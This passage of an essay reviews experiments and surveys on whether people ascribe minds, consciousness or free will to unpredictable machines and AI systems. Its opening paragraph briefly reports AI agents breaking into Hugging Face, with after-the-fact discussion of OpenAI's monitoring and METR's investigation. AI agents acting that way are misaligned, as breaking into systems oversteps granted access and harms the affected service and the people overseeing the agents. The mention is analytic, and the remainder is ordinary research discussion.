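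Explaining a surprise afterwards is also much easier than predicting it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be true, but its engineers developed that monitoring knowing what had happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. METR's own investigation of the attack did not cover these questions.

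Economists had a similar dispute about the flash crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara claimed that their measure of imbalance between buying and selling had signalled the crash more than an hour before it happened. When Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated the measure, they found that it had peaked only after the crash.

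## Surveys and experiments on what people believe about unpredictable machines

METR's investigators could explain the attack on Hugging Face without deciding whether the agents had minds. People are less cautious about treating their own computers as if they had minds. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) cites research in which 79 per cent of people scolded their computer when it failed to do what they wanted, and 73 per cent cursed it.

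Experiments suggest that people ascribe more mind to things they cannot predict or control, although someone who shouts at a computer may not believe that it can hear. This tendency helps explain why it seems natural to assume that unpredictable behaviour requires free will or self-awareness.

### Gadgets with a mind of their own

Waytz and colleagues first asked 49 students to mark on a line how much their computer appeared to have a mind of its own, and on another line how often it gave them trouble. The correlation between the two was 0.52. When they asked another 63 students whether their computer behaved as if it had its own beliefs and desires, the correlation with trouble was 0.34. Students with troublesome computers may also have known less about them, so these results do not show that unpredictability made the computers seem to have minds.

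In the next experiment, the researchers varied predictability themselves. They gave 32 people descriptions of 30 gadgets, half in a predictable version and half in an unpredictable one. One gadget was Clocky, a furry alarm clock. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, it simply did one or the other. Participants were told to take the questions literally, and they rated each gadget from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

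| Average rating | Predictable gadgets | Unpredictable gadgets |
|---|---|---|
| How far the participant could control it | 5.11 | 2.85 |
| Mind, including free will, consciousness and emotions | 1.69 | 2.02 |
| Attractiveness | 3.44 | 2.77 |
| Efficiency | 4.11 | 3.34 |

People ascribed more mind to the unpredictable gadgets but found them less attractive and less efficient, so they were not just giving higher ratings to gadgets they liked. The difference in ascribed mind is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The paper reports an effect size of 1.03, which psychologists normally call large, but the difference is only a third of a point on a seven-point scale, or about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings.

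The unpredictable versions also took control away from the owner, so loss of control may have caused some of the effect. To separate the two, researchers could describe a Clocky that always runs away and nobody can reprogram. The same problem affects an earlier study that Waytz and colleagues describe, in which people who could not control a set of moving marbles described them as acting intentionally more often than people who could.

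One possible explanation is that we think of people as unpredictable, so an unpredictable gadget reminds us of a person. The researchers checked this by asking 39 other people whether predictable or random movement was more typical of a human. Twenty-four chose predictable movement, so this explanation is probably wrong.

Waytz and colleagues think the cause is a basic wish to understand and control our surroundings. We know a lot about how people think, and we use this knowledge when we have nothing better. Two of their other experiments support this explanation. People ascribed more mind to an agent when they had an incentive to predict its behaviour accurately, and they found an agent more predictable and easier to understand when they thought of it in human terms. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) also cites studies in which people who wanted control and predictability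 were more likely to think of God in human terms or to emphasise other people's mental states.

On this account, people ascribe minds to unpredictable things partly to make them predictable, which Dennett also saw as the purpose of the intentional stance. But ascribing a mind to something can make it seem more predictable without helping anyone predict it. A driver who says her car "hates cold mornings" may have noticed a real pattern and can plan for it. If she says the car is "in a mood" whenever it fails to start, she may feel she understands it better, but she still can't tell whether it will start tomorrow.

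### Randomness mistaken for choice

In the first experiment of *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will* (2011), by the psychologists Jeffrey Ebert and Daniel Wegner, people followed prompts to carry out a series of actions. Those whose prompts came in a random order felt they had chosen their actions more freely than those whose prompts followed a fixed pattern, although the prompts determined the actions in both groups.

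In the second experiment, people watched animated characters and judged those that acted randomly to be freer, even when most of the randomness came from the characters' surroundings. By the same reasoning, a robot vacuum cleaner would seem to have more free will in a room full of scattered toys than in an empty one, because it would change direction more often.

*Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (2020) reports that people ascribed different degrees of consciousness to an agent depending on whether its behaviour was deterministically caused. The effect seemed to come at least partly from what they thought about the agent's free will, responsibility and capacity for deliberate choice.

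### From a sign to a precondition

In these experiments, people treated unpredictability as a sign of a mind. The claim that unpredictability requires a mind is much stronger, and the experiments did not test how people come to believe it. Everyday experience is one plausible source of that belief.

Suppose a man notices 100 surprising actions in a month, 95 by people and pets and five by machines. He can reasonably guess that the next one will come from something with a mind. But if he forgets the five exceptions, he will conclude that a machine needs a mind to surprise people. His figures also depend on which machines he has met. If he owns a kettle and a toaster, few of his surprises will come from machines, but if he supervises AI agents for a living, many may.

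Nahmias, Allen and Loveall note in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* that, until now, we have assumed that anything that seemed autonomous and responsible was also conscious. They argue that we may think these traits must go together only because we have never seen them apart.

Many people probably do not go as far as the man in the example. Participants in the gadget experiment rated unpredictable gadgets at an average of only 2.02 for having a mind, on a scale where 1 meant none at all. They apparently accepted that an alarm clock could be unpredictable and have almost no mind. To find out how common the stronger belief is, a survey would have to ask directly whether a machine without free will or awareness could surprise its makers.

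Some evidence concerns the fearful form of the assumption, in which a machine becomes self-aware and then rebels. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. "Sentient" meant able to sense and feel. "Autonomous" meant able to govern itself, which is closer to choosing one's own goals than to autonomy in the engineering sense.

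Calling the AI sentient made people see it as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of calling it autonomous on how sentient it seemed. People who are told that a machine has feelings therefore tend to infer that it also governs itself, much as the films suggest. But calling the AI autonomous made it seem more threatening than calling it sentient did. The incidents of 2026 suggest that it is more useful to worry about an AI's independence than about its feelings.

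Explaining why people believe that unpredictability requires a mind does not show whether the belief is true. We can find that out only by examining unpredictable systems, including those that plainly have no mind.

### What people think a free machine would need

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, studied when people would ascribe free will to a machine by asking 179 people to imagine machines that look, talk and act just like humans. Some read that the machines were conscious, felt pain and emotions, and consciously deliberated, while others read that the machines did none of this. Both groups then read about Sal, a machine that finds a man's wallet in a coffee shop and either returns or steals it.

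People rated their agreement that Sal acted of his own free will on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.98 if he was conscious and 2.97 if he was not. Consciousness accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.34). Whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it made no significant difference.

By stipulation, the conscious and unconscious machines behave identically, so an observer would find them equally hard to predict. Lower predictability therefore can't explain why some people ascribed free will only to the conscious Sal. However, some participants didn't accept the premise. Of the 94 who read about the unconscious Sal, 26 did not agree even slightly that a machine could lack consciousness and still behave just like a human.

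In another of Shepherd's experiments, 144 people read about Jim, who punches a man in a bar. In some versions Jim is violent and often starts fights, while in others he is peaceful and gives money to pacifist organisations. The peaceful man's punch would have been much more surprising to anyone who knew him. But when Jim used a hand he could consciously control, people rated the peaceful man's punch as slightly less free, at 5.37 out of 6 compared with 5.80 for the violent man. When a neurological defect left Jim with no conscious control over the hand, the ratings fell to 2.14 for the peaceful man and 2.91 for the violent man.

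This result seems to conflict with Ebert and Wegner's finding that random behaviour looks freer. The results may differ because Shepherd's participants knew about Jim's character and what he could control, while people watching an animated figure knew little about it except how it moved. If so, people may treat unpredictability as a sign of free will mainly when they know little else about the agent.

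In a chapter of a book edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims, Nahmias and colleagues tried to find out which aspects of consciousness matter when people ascribe free will. They gave 278 students descriptions of humanlike robots that either had conscious experiences or only appeared to. Students ascribed more free will to the conscious robots, but the effect was much smaller than Shepherd's and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). Their figures imply that consciousness explained about 1.4 per cent of the variation.

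The students' views about emotions accounted statistically for this small effect. Those who thought that the robots could feel guilt, pride or regret, or simpler emotions such as fear, ascribed more free will to them. Once the researchers controlled for these views, describing the robots as conscious made no further difference. Nor did it matter whether students thought the robots experienced sounds and smells. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that we regard an agent as free only if its choices matter to it. But the students answered all these questions in the same survey, so their views about free will may have influenced their views about emotions instead.

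The researchers also told some students that the robots learned from experience, and others that programmers had supplied everything the robots needed to know. This made no detectable difference to how much free will the students ascribed to the robots. Lovelace and Samuel thought it important that a machine only follows its instructions, so one might expect a robot that learns to seem freer. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people may think of all robots as programmed, and that a few sentences about learning are not enough to change their minds.

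### What people think about existing systems

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people credited AI systems with a moderate ability to plan and act but little ability to feel. If whether people ascribe free will to something depends on whether they think it can feel, we would expect most people to deny that these systems have free will.

Astobiza (2023) reports in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?* that people deny that machines have either. Participants read that driving is one of the most unpredictable activities, then considered John, who sits in a self-driving car. In one version he touches the steering wheel, and in the other he does not. Participants answered yes or no to whether John, or the car, had acted freely, and they attributed free will to John more consistently than to the car.

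The study had only 25 participants, all from Spain. Astobiza gives a margin of error of 20 percentage points, which may be too low because the participants were a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach. List cites the study as evidence that the public generally does not think AI systems have free will. List may well be right about public opinion, but 25 people are too few to establish it.

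Larger surveys have asked about consciousness. In 2023, one in five adults in a nationally representative American survey by the Sentience Institute believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

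| Date | Median estimate, AI researchers | Median estimate, public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The public's median estimate of 5 per cent for 2024 is consistent with the Sentience Institute's result. About half of the participants gave an estimate of 5 per cent or less, but a fifth of them could still have been confident that such systems already existed.

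In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some existing AI systems were conscious, while about 39 per cent thought that some future systems would be. Almost 60 per cent of respondents were compatibilists about free will. Most philosophers therefore do not think determinism alone would prevent a machine from having free will, though many may think machines lack it for other reasons.

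These surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, and opinions may have changed since. They also had no questions about whether AI systems are predictable. A researcher who is certain that no AI system has experiences can still expect one to do something nobody foresaw.

### Whether common usage settles the question

Someone might reply that "free will" means what people ordinarily use it to mean. If most people would not ascribe free will to a machine without feelings, then the machine lacks it, even if philosophers disagree. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* uses the experiments by Shepherd and by Nahmias and colleagues in roughly this way, to argue that List's three conditions for free will are not enough. List also appeals to ordinary usage by presenting his conditions as an account of what common sense requires.

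How people ordinarily use the term "free will" matters, because a philosopher who defines it in a way nobody else would recognise is discussing something else. But Shepherd does not think popular opinion decides which theory of free will is true, since arguments or scientific evidence may outweigh it. He thinks philosophers who depart from common sense should be able to justify doing so.

People also use "free will" less consistently than the reply requires. The average rating for the unconscious Sal was 2.97, not far below the middle of the scale, and answers varied widely, so many people must have leaned towards saying that he had free will. In the experiment by Nahmias and colleagues, consciousness made little difference to people's answers. If people disagree this much, ordinary usage cannot give "free will" a precise meaning.

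Even if everyone agreed, we would learn only what to call a machine. English speakers once commonly called whales fish, but nobody could have worked out from this whether whales breathe air. Similarly, people who decide that Sal lacks free will because he feels nothing still don't know whether he will return the wallet.

The replies of Turing's Manchester program are hard to predict, whatever word we use for them. Someone could insist that "unpredictable" properly applies only to things with a will, but we would then need another word for the program.
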